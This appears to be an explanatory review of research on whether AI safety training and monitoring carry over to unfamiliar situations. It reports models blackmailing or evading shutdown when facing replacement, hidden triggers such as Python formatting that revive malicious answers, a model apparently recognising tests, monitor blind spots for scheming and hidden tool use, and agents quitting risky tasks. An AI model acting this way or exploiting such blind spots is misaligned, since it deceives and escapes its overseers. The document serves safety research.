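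The model acted as an email agent in a fictional company, where it faced replacement and had an opportunity to blackmail someone, leak information or commit murder. It misbehaved in 79.1% of runs before training and 3.8% after. In a separate test, the rate at which it pursued goals such as evading shutdown fell from 56.6% to 19.7%. Its score for carrying out harmful requests with tools fell less, from 22.6 to 14.8 out of 100, while its score on harmless tasks stayed the same.

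These results show that safe behaviour can carry over from single questions to many-step tasks. The subject matter changed less than the format, because the training dilemmas also included unauthorised actions by agents. Much of the improvement depended on the model reasoning before it acted. With reasoning turned off, the trained model misbehaved in 38.4% of the email runs, compared with 84.0% for the original model.

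Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had already found that the kind of training example matters. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all of the safety training for Claude 4 consisted of chat without tools. This had been enough for models used mainly for chat, but Claude 4 sometimes resorted to blackmail when acting as an agent in fictional tests. Kutasov and colleagues think that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, which includes many stories about badly behaved AI.

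Researchers tried several kinds of additional training on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved in three tests involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Additional training | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 cases like the tests, with good behaviour | 15% |
| Similar cases, with the assistant also explaining its values | About 3% |
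| A larger set of cases with explanations (85 million tokens) | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas (3 million tokens) | About 1% |

The advice conversations are much less like the tests, because the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only discusses it. Training on them still worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about test-like cases, and the resulting model also did better in a broader automated audit. The quality of the answers was crucial. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate was 19%. *SIGMA* provides some evidence that reasons matter, since training was less effective when its specification listed only the titles of the principles, without the explanations.

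Training a model on cases like the tests can also make the tests less informative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on such cases and almost never attempted blackmail in the test. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such cases.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports further evidence that safe behaviour carries over to new contexts. The researchers had AI agents develop training methods against ten known failures, including deception and excessive flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody tested whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

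Despite these successes, Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey, who leads research at Anthropic on the internal workings of its models, also mentions real incidents in which Claude and other systems attacked outside computers or tried to cover up forbidden actions. His assessment is compatible with the experiments, since they show that some training carries over to some tests, while he is describing what usually happens across a company's whole training effort. Researchers can't yet predict which training will carry over, so they have to test each method in contexts unlike its examples.

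### When the familiar context is the dangerous one

A model can also behave badly in contexts like its training and well elsewhere, the reverse of the problem discussed so far. In earlier work, Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without telling the user, and the models then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) examined whether common remedies remove this problem or only hide it.

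One remedy is to mix good examples in with the bad ones. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model never gave a malicious answer when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but it gave one 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip. These answers weren't about poisoned fish, so a broader tendency had survived but appeared only in contexts related to the sea.

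The effect was stronger with insecure code. GPT-4o trained on a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation gave malicious answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary test questions. When the instructions asked it to format its answer as a string of Python code, the rate rose to 22.3%. The questions were the same and had nothing to do with programming.

Another remedy is to train on good examples after the bad ones. After 10,000 good examples, the model passed the ordinary test almost perfectly, but with the Python format it still gave malicious answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times as often as without it. This is rare, but the original model never did so. At that rate, an assistant that answers a million questions in that format would give about 4,000 malicious answers.

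Dubiński and colleagues also tested inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour seem acceptable, so that the model won't adopt it more generally. After training, the instruction often triggered the behaviour, and in some experiments, instructions with the opposite meaning did too. The problem was smaller, but still present, when the model trained on its own answers.

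A novelty detector would be a poor safeguard here, because the trigger makes the input more like the training data. A detector trained on the same mixture might give a prompt about a fishing trip, or one formatted as a Python string, a lower novelty score than an ordinary question. To test for this kind of failure, testers need some idea of what was in the training data so they can imitate its topics and formats.

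### Can a monitor catch a failure it has never seen?

Developers often run a guard model alongside the main model to classify each conversation as safe or unsafe. The guard model is also trained on examples, so it may miss new kinds of failure. This is hard to test because existing guard models were trained on huge datasets that may already contain any failure a researcher thinks of.

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by training its own monitors on restricted data. In its benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), a monitor can use only a pretrained model, about 85,000 conversations labelled safe or unsafe, and about 534,000 general examples of following instructions. The training data is not supposed to contain any of the seven kinds of failure in the test. A language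 model checked samples of it and usually found apparent matches in fewer than 1% of conversations, and most of those were the checker's mistakes. The pretrained models had probably read about many of these failures, but they had no examples of them labelled unsafe.

Feng and colleagues combine the guard model's score with a novelty score:

combined score = guard score + λ × novelty score.

A conversation can therefore raise an alarm because it looks unsafe, unfamiliar, or a little of both. The threshold is set so that 1% of familiar, safe conversations exceed it. λ is the largest value that doesn't reduce recall on familiar kinds of unsafe conversation, so the new failures aren't used to tune it.

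They tried two main novelty scores. One is the text's perplexity according to a model trained on the safe conversations. The other is the Mahalanobis distance between the guard model's features for the conversation and those for safe training conversations. The table shows recall with Google's Gemma 2 9B, first using the guard model alone and then adding both novelty scores.

| Failure | What the assistant does | Guard alone | Guard and novelty |
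|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling | Tries to control the user's actions | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Extreme sycophancy | Flatters the user and endorses false or harmful beliefs | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Jailbreaks | Answers a disguised harmful request | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | Suspects a test and plans long-term harm | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Hidden tool use | Uses a tool secretly, for example to send data to outsiders | 2.8% | 2.2% |
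| Missing tools | Pretends that a tool exists or that a failed action worked | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | Writes code with security flaws | 0.0% | 0.6% |

Feng and colleagues report that adding Mahalanobis distance and perplexity to a monitor raises average recall from 38.8% to 45.7%. Those averages include a set of familiar unsafe conversations, on which recall is about 91% with or without them. On the seven sets of new failures alone, average recall rises from 31.3% to 39.2%. Adding only Mahalanobis distance gives 38.1%, and adding only perplexity gives 36.3%. An ensemble of five guard models did slightly worse than a single one because its members gave almost the same scores.

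The monitors did worst on three sets whose prompts are unlike those in training, so they don't reliably detect a conversation just because it is plainly new. In one example, a user asks for a pizza and the assistant calls a function that calculates mortgage payments. Most of the words in the function call are ordinary, so the average perplexity stays low. Sycophantic answers are easier to detect because they contain unusual flattery throughout. Mahalanobis distance has a different weakness, which is that the guard model's features for familiar conversations vary mostly along one line, from safe to unsafe. Feng and colleagues think the model discards distinctions that its training never required, as did the image classifier that gave dogs the features of cats.

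### Larger guard models and more varied training

In the Qwen2.5 family, increasing the guard model's size from 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters raised average recall over all eight sets from 29.3% to 36.0%. Adding both novelty scores to the smallest model raised its recall slightly more, to 36.7%. In the Gemma family, however, the smallest model reached only 34.8% with both scores, while the medium and large models reached 38.8% and 40.4% without the scores. With both scores, the largest Gemma model also did worse than the medium one (40.8% compared with 45.7%), possibly because Feng and colleagues used the same training settings for every size.

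They also tested whether more varied training data would help. For each kind of failure, they trained a guard model on the original data and the other six kinds. Some kinds are similar, such as the two involving tools, so they compared this model with six others, each trained on only one of the other kinds. They counted a failure as caught by the six if any of them flagged it. If variety itself helps, the single model should do better than the six combined.

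| Failure (Gemma 2 9B) | Original data | Any of six models | One model, six extra kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% |

Varied data clearly helped with scheming and hidden tool use but made little difference or did harm elsewhere, and its effect differed between models. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on it alone. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the single model because six models with a 1% false alarm rate each can together flag up to 6% of safe conversations. The single model caught an average of 51.8% of failures across the seven kinds, compared with 39.2% for the original guard model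 with novelty scores. Part of that advantage comes from similarities between the kinds, but the result suggests that a developer who can collect more varied failures should do so and also add a novelty detector.

### The cost of flagging harmless novelty

MOOD also includes 500 harmless conversations translated into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them. Adding perplexity raised the false alarm rate to 10.9%, and adding Mahalanobis distance raised it to 98.4%. The 1% limit holds only for conversations like those used to set the threshold. If 1,000 of a company's 100,000 harmless conversations were in a language new to the monitor, the version with Mahalanobis distance would raise about 984 false alarms on them, almost as many as the 990 on the other 99,000.

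When Feng and colleagues added 20 Swahili conversations to the data for the Mahalanobis detector, its false alarm rate on Swahili fell to 7.6%, and its average recall on the unsafe sets stayed at 44.8%. A developer can therefore reduce false alarms on a harmless kind of novelty with a few examples, once someone has recognised it. But people have to review the alarms first, and the next unfamiliar language or format may cause more false alarms. The benchmark contains no harmful conversations in Swahili, so it can't show whether the added examples would make the detector miss them.

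### How far is a safety test from real use?

If a model behaves safely in 300 independent test cases, its failure rate on cases of that kind is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. In real use, the rate could be higher by as much as the total variation distance between the test cases and the real ones. A distance of 0.1 would allow a failure rate of up to about 11%. The distance between short written questions and a week of an agent's work is probably close to 1, which would allow almost any failure rate.

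A classifier trained to tell test conversations from real ones would give another measure of distance. Some models can already make this distinction themselves. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's misalignment rate unexpectedly fell to 0% in Anthropic's pre-release tests. In a talk on the same work, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the speaker attributes this to the model recognising when it was being tested. Training on cases like the blackmail test may also have contributed to the model's low score on that test. Either way, a model that can tell tests from real use can behave differently in the two, so a perfect test score is weak evidence about its behaviour in real use.

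However, a distance based on how conversations look would often mislead. Asking for a Python string changes only a few lines of the prompt, yet it made malicious answers far more common. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often in a test story when the AI in it had a name other than Claude. By contrast, the training in *SIGMA* had a completely different format from the email tests, and its effects carried over well. A useful distance would have to give more weight to differences that change the model's behaviour, as discrepancy does for classifiers.

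The four differences listed by Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young would be a reasonable starting point. Researchers could present the same dilemma as a direct question, then hide it among ordinary emails, then add working tools, and finally spread it over many steps, recording how often the model acts unsafely each time. Kutasov and colleagues added unneeded tools to some of their chat training examples, which made misbehaviour in the agent tests decline slightly faster. This suggests that the mere presence of tools accounts for part of the distance between chat and agent contexts.

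Nobody seems to have published a measure of the distance between contexts that predicts how much less safely a model will behave in real use than in a test. Levit and colleagues measured how far a test set was from real requests to a Microsoft application, but their score doesn't measure how safely the model responds. The novelty scores in MOOD measure how far a conversation is from the monitor's training data, not how far real use is from a test. To check any proposed distance, researchers would need to know how often models misbehave in real use. This is hard to measure because real conversations are often private and serious failures may be very rare. If an agent causes serious harm once in 100,000 tasks, researchers would have to examine about 300,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of finding at least one case.

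## What should a system do when a situation is unfamiliar?

In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut argues that no learner can always generalise correctly, because the training data sometimes don't contain the answer. His example is a robot that has learned to make coffee on an empty worktop and then meets a worktop with a vase on it. Breaking the vase could be bad, good or neutral, and the training data fit all three because they never included a vase. More varied training could cover vases but not everything else that might turn up in a kitchen, and constant human supervision becomes impractical as the number of systems grows. He therefore wants systems to recognise unfamiliar situations themselves and act cautiously.

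A system that has recognised an unfamiliar situation can continue anyway, abstain from the task, fall back on a default action that its developers consider safe, or ask someone for help.

### Weighing an error against a stop

Suppose a system that continues has a probability p of making an error, an error costs h, and stopping costs c. Continuing then costs p × h on average, so the system should stop if

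p > c / h.

For example, an agent that pays a company's bills might receive an invoice with new bank details. If the agent pays it and the details are fraudulent, the company loses £2,000. The other options also have drawbacks, and some leave a small chance of the same loss.

| Response | Certain cost | Chance of losing £2,000 | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue: pay the new account | £0 | 2% | £40 |
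| Abstain: leave the bill unpaid | £30 | 0% | £30 |
| Safe default: pay the supplier's old account | £12 | 0.2% | £16 |
| Ask a clerk | £8 | 0.1% | £10 |

Asking is the cheapest option here. If the chance of fraud were only 0.3%, continuing would be better, because it would cost £6 on average. If the clerk were away and waiting cost another £25, the safe default would be best. If the bank could reverse a wrong payment for £100, the agent should pay, because a 2% chance of losing £100 costs only £2 on average.

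Novelty matters in this calculation only if it changes p, the probability of error, which is the hardest number to obtain. To convert a novelty score into a probability, developers need records of how often the system was wrong on cases with similar scores, and most of their records come from familiar cases. The problem gets worse as the stakes rise. If an error cost £2 million and asking cost £10, the agent should ask whenever p exceeded one in 200,000. Nobody can estimate so small a probability in an unfamiliar situation, so in practice the rule becomes to ask whenever the situation is unfamiliar.

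The calculation also treats each invoice separately, although the clerk's answer about one may settle a similar case later. Plaut and others have written a series of papers on how quickly a system can learn from such answers and how safe it is in the meantime.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Most learning algorithms with proven guarantees try every kind of behaviour and rely on later gains to make up for early mistakes. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, show why this fails when mistakes are permanent. Suppose an agent has two untried actions, one leading to a reward of 1 at every later step and the other to a reward of 0 forever. The agent can't tell them apart without trying one, and it can't undo a wrong choice. It therefore needs information from elsewhere, which in these papers comes from a mentor, who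 shows the agent what they would do in its current state.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) defines catastrophe as any irreparable harm and assigns each step a probability of avoiding it. The chance of avoiding catastrophe at every step is the product of these probabilities, so an agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps. A low average risk is therefore not enough, and the agent's total risk has to approach that of the mentor it asks for help.

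In general, an agent provably cannot avoid catastrophe unless it keeps asking a mentor for help. Even if the mentor never causes a catastrophe, any algorithm that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause one in the worst case. An agent can ask less and less often and still avoid catastrophe if the mentor's policy belongs to a set that is simple enough to learn. A set with finite VC dimension is sufficient, provided that the situations the agent meets are not too heavily concentrated on a few possibilities.

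### Asking when no similar state is on record

The agent also needs some way to apply advice from one state to another. Let μ(s, a) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe if the agent takes action a in state s, and let π(s) be the mentor's action there. Local generalisation is the assumption that, for some constant L and any two states s and s′,

|μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, π(s′))| ≤ L × distance(s, s′).

Both terms on the left concern what happens in s, one using the mentor's advice for s itself and the other using advice the mentor gave for s′. If L is 0.05 and the states are 0.1 apart, using the advice for s′ can add at most half a percentage point to the risk. This is an upper limit, so advice from a distant state may still be perfectly good. Without the assumption, no algorithm can reliably avoid catastrophe, even if the mentor's policy is simple.

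At each step, the algorithm works as follows:

1. An ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action.
2. The agent looks through the states it has previously asked about because they were unfamiliar. Among those where the mentor chose the proposed action, it finds the one nearest to the current state.
3. If that state is within a distance ε, the agent takes the proposed action.
4. Otherwise it asks the mentor, does what the mentor would do, and adds the state and the advice to its record.

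The agent also asks at random now and then, and uses those answers to train the learning algorithm.

The proposed action may be wrong even when the agent finds a similar state. But the mentor chose the same action in a state no more than ε away, so by local generalisation the mistake adds at most Lε to the risk. If the learning algorithm makes R such mistakes, the total added risk is at most LεR. A smaller ε makes the agent safer but increases the number of requests, since fewer states count as similar to those on record.

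### The price of many dimensions

Plaut and colleagues extend the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. They define regret as the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's, if each started from the same state and acted alone. Under this definition, an agent's regret keeps growing after it falls into a permanent trap. Some earlier definitions compare the mentor and agent only in the states that the agent reaches, so regret stops growing once the agent is trapped, because the mentor couldn't do better from there either.

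The proof applies the earlier result to the agent's chances of reaching each possible next state. If the agent's actions change where it ends up with a total probability of at most δ, then over T steps it loses at most about δT in reward for that reason. Since δ shrinks as T grows, this loss grows more slowly than T. With suitable settings, the regret and the number of requests both grow no faster than

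T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

ignoring constants and logarithms, where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. The exponent is below 1, so regret per step and requests per step both approach zero. Over a long enough time, the agent does nearly as well as its mentor and hardly ever needs to ask. Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first proof that an agent can achieve both in an unknown environment with unlimited possible states, permanent mistakes and no resets.

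But "long enough" can be very long, because the agent has to collect advice throughout the space of possible states. If each state consists of n numbers between 0 and 1, and ε is 0.1, the agent has roughly 10 separate regions to ask about when n = 1 and 10 billion when n = 10. The table shows how this affects the bound.

| Dimensions | Bound over a million steps | Steps needed for the bound to fall to 1% of steps |
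|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 100,000 | 10¹² |
| 10 | 530,000 | 10⁴⁴ |
| 100 | 934,000 | 10⁴⁰⁴ |

With 10 dimensions, the theorem allows the agent to ask for help on more than half of the steps in a million-step run. These are worst-case limits, and real environments may be easier. The agent in the theorem also starts with no advice, and Plaut and colleagues expect that earlier examples could improve the bounds significantly. They say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It is designed only to match the mentor, so an agent with a careless mentor may learn to be careless.

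### Where would the distance come from?

The theorems assume that the agent can measure exactly how far it is from the nearest state on record. Plaut uses X-rays to show why this is difficult. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot probably carry similar risks of cancer, so advice about one should apply to the other. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, local generalisation could fail when size is described by a single number, and a better description would place the two spots far apart. He leaves open the question of whether standard out-of-distribution detectors in effect measure distances in a suitable space.

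At least some learned features don't separate situations that need different treatment. The image classifier described earlier gave dogs almost the same features as cats, so its detectors treated them as close together. If a dog and a cat needed different treatment, the distance between them would be close to zero even though applying advice about one to the other would be a serious mistake. A richer description could separate them, but it might need more dimensions, which would worsen the bound on requests. Separating such situations therefore conflicts with limiting requests, unless the situations that occur in practice vary in only a few ways.

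A person can also tell the system what counts as similar. Gupta, Admoni and Bajcsy (2025), in *Adapting by Analogy*, trained a robot arm to put pens and markers into a mug, then gave it a pencil. Their system asks an expert for help if the scene looks unfamiliar and the most similar training examples suggest different actions. The expert gives a short description, such as "match pencils with pens", instead of demonstrating the movement, and the robot reuses what it learned with pens. On this task and a second one, sweeping up rubbish, the method raised the success rate with unfamiliar objects by 76 percentage points, in tests with ten runs per object.

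The robot made about one to five requests per run of around 100 steps. It asked nearly four times per run about crumpled paper, which was in its training data, so some requests were unnecessary if the robot should ask only about new objects. The method also works only if a behaviour the robot has already learned suits the new object. Otherwise, the expert has no useful comparison to offer.

### When there is nobody to ask

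In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study an agent without a mentor. The agent has a policy that works well in familiar situations, and at each step it either commits to that policy or abstains. Abstaining always scores 0, and the agent learns nothing from it. Committing scores at most 1, but its losses have no limit. They assume that the reward can't change faster than a fixed rate, L, as the agent moves away from a central, fully familiar situation.

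The algorithm draws a boundary around that central situation and always abstains outside it. It divides the inside into small cells and commits in each cell until it learns from the rewards there that abstaining would be better. The agent can make mistakes inside the boundary, but these are limited because the reward can fall only so far over that distance. The boundary is further out for longer runs, which leave the agent more time to recover from a given loss.

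Liaw and Plaut also prove that some caution is necessary, since an algorithm that always commits at the first step can have infinite expected regret if extremely unfamiliar situations are common enough. If every situation is very unfamiliar, they show that no algorithm does well, because committing even once might be disastrous and always abstaining might waste a good policy.

For any fixed distribution of situations, the algorithm's regret per step approaches zero. Part of the regret bound grows as T^((n+1)/(n+2)) multiplied by (ln T)^(n+1). The exponent on T is smaller than in the bound with a mentor, but the logarithmic factor makes the bound large for moderate T. Over a million steps in one dimension, this part is about 1.9 million, ignoring constants, whereas an agent that never acted would lose at most a million. The bound improves on never acting only after about 25 million steps.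 The algorithm also requires the value of L in advance, unlike the algorithm with a mentor.

### Safe defaults and declared operating domains

Abstaining is often unsafe once an action is under way. A surgical robot can't safely abandon an operation halfway through a cut, and a car can't safely stop in the fast lane of a motorway.

Makers of driverless vehicles plan a fallback for unfamiliar situations. They declare an operational design domain, which lists the conditions a vehicle is built for, such as certain roads, speeds, weather and times of day. Under SAE J3016, the engineering standard that defines the levels of driving automation, a highly automated vehicle that can't continue must reach a "minimal risk condition" without human help. In sudden fog, for example, it might slow down and park on the hard shoulder. Most of the listed conditions are easy to measure, and engineers can test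 the fallback manoeuvre before anyone needs it.

A declared domain covers only the conditions it lists. In 2018 an automated test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. According to Plaut, US investigators found that one cause was the car's inability to identify a pedestrian crossing outside a normal crosswalk. A list of roads and weather conditions would not have excluded that situation.

The default can also be wrong in an unfamiliar situation. In October 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. The taxi stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions, but here staying still would have been safer. Choosing a safe default therefore depends on recognising the situation, which a system may be unable to do when the situation is unfamiliar.

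An agent can avoid part of this problem by checking whether the situation is familiar before it starts an action it can't interrupt. For example, an agent can easily abandon a bank transfer before it sends the money, but may be unable to reverse the transfer afterwards.

### Letting language-model agents quit

Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, tested whether agents would stop at such points if given the option. They used ToolEmu, in which one language model acts as the agent and another simulates its tools, such as bank accounts, door locks and medical records. In the 144 tasks, the user means no harm but leaves out something important. For example, one user asks the agent to send their entire Bitcoin balance to the address in a note, but the note contains two.

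Twelve models attempted every task under three sets of instructions. The basic set didn't mention quitting. Another told the agent it could quit at any time. The most detailed set required it to quit if it couldn't rule out harm from any of its options or needed more information to act safely, but told it not to quit if it could first gather information safely. A language model scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

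Telling agents they could quit raised safety by only 0.17 on average. The detailed instructions raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Bonagiri and colleagues conclude that agents have a "compulsion to act" that they overcome only when given explicit directions. In the Bitcoin example, the agent that was only told it could quit noticed the ambiguity but sent the money anyway.

The averages conceal large differences between models. The table shows the effect of the detailed instructions on five of them.

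| Model | Tasks quit | Change in safety | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72% | +1.22 | −0.02 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | +0.97 | −0.31 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19% | +0.29 | +0.06 |
| GPT-5 | 12% | +0.33 | −0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | −0.04 | +0.03 |

Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks and remained almost as helpful. Bonagiri and colleagues suggest that agents mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly anyway. Claude's helpfulness was also low to begin with, at about 1 out of 3. But every task was deliberately risky and ambiguous, so the experiment doesn't show how often the same instructions would make an agent abandon ordinary, clear requests, where quitting would reduce helpfulness more.

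Part of the gain in safety also comes from the scoring, because an agent that takes no risky action gets full marks for safety, even if it quits at the start. Plaut, who supervised the study, adds that the study doesn't separate the effect of quitting from the effect of telling an agent to be careful. He plans to test instructions that mention safety but not quitting. Still, the instructions take a minute to add and need no retraining, so developers can easily try them on their own tasks.

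### Predicting a robot's failure

Robots that learn by imitating people can often cope with some novelty, so stopping at every unfamiliar sight would waste much of their ability. FIPER, the system Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) present in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, therefore measures both novelty and the robot's uncertainty about what to do next. It raises an alarm only if both have been high over a recent period.

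One method measures novelty by training a network to reproduce the outputs of a second network, which has random, fixed weights, on observations from successful runs. The two networks tend to agree on familiar observations and differ on new ones, so the difference between their outputs serves as a novelty score. The method measures uncertainty by having the robot's policy generate many possible plans for the next few movements and calculating their entropy, which is low when the plans form a few tight groups and high when they are scattered. A robot that can pass an obstacle on the left or the right may produce two very different groups of plans and still be sure how to carry out either, so measuring only how far apart the plans are would be misleading.

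FIPER needs no examples of failure. Römer and colleagues set its thresholds using 50 successful runs for each simulated task and 10 for each real one. They tested it on five tasks, including stacking blocks and folding a rope into a pretzel shape, with changes such as blocks of a different size.

| Alarm rule | Failures caught | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Both signals, sensitive thresholds | 91% | 35% |
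| Both signals, cautious thresholds | 72% | 16% |
| Either signal, sensitive thresholds | 100% | 95% |

With the sensitive thresholds, alarms for failing runs came on average 30% of the way through the time allowed for the task. FIPER's balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of failures and successes it classified correctly) was 78%, compared with 69% for the best earlier method. These figures may be slightly optimistic, because Römer and colleagues chose the type of threshold and the length of the time window using results from the same five tasks.

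Requiring both signals prevents most of the false alarms that either would cause alone, but 35% is still a lot. The cautious thresholds come with a guarantee on false alarms, but only in familiar conditions, as with other detectors.

### The people who answer the alarms

Every alarm or request for help takes someone's time, and people who receive too many false alarms start to ignore them. This alarm fatigue, a familiar problem with hospital monitors, can make a more sensitive detector less safe. Suppose a warehouse's robots perform 4,000 tasks a day and fail at 5% of them. FIPER's sensitive setting would give supervisors 182 real alarms and 1,330 false ones a day, while its cautious setting would give them 144 real alarms and 608 false ones. If the number of alarms at the sensitive setting led supervisors to overlook half of the real ones, they would catch 91 failures a day, compared with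 144 at the cautious setting if they checked every alarm.

The decision rule can include this cost. In the invoice example, the clerk had a 0.1% chance of approving a fraudulent payment. If constant questions raised that to 1.5%, asking would cost £38 on average, nearly as much as not asking. A system should therefore save its questions for cases where the answer could change what it does. Gupta and colleagues' robot does this by checking whether its most similar examples suggest different actions.

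A system that asks a person for help still needs a safe default, because even an attentive person may respond too slowly. A car travelling at 108 km/h covers 150 metres in the five seconds that a driver might need to look up and take over. The person may also be distracted, as in the Tempe crash, where the test car's backup driver was looking at a phone. Plaut accepts that people can't respond quickly enough to check every action, and says that an agent should do nothing or follow a safe fallback until help arrives.

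There may also be too few people to ask. Plaut argues that agents in high-stakes work should always have at least partial supervision, but he expects commercial pressure to lead some companies to deploy them without it. This is one reason he studies agents that have no mentor.

### Systems that would rather not ask

All of these methods work less well if an agent has a reason to hide its uncertainty, and ordinary training can create one. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for completing a task and 0 for failing or stopping. Continuing never scores worse than stopping, so training favours continuing however slim the chance of success. If failing instead loses the agent 9 points, stopping is better once the chance of failure exceeds 10%. Developers can apply this penalty only to failures they notice.

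Misaligned agents, which have goals of their own, would be a harder problem because, as Plaut agrees, they would probably misreport their uncertainty and avoid asking for help. He intends his approach as part of the training that should prevent such agents, not as a way to catch them after deployment. If developers can make an agent uncertain about its true objective, it has a reason to ask for help, because the answers help it learn what that objective is.

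That depends on training producing the uncertainty. The CoinRun agents that could ask for help mostly did so only after they had passed the coin. They had no reason to conceal their uncertainty, but it wasn't about the thing that mattered. Developers can also place the check outside the agent, as with a vehicle's declared domain or a separate monitor, so that stopping the agent doesn't depend on whether it asks for help. An outside check can still miss unfamiliar failures, as the guard models in the previous section often did.
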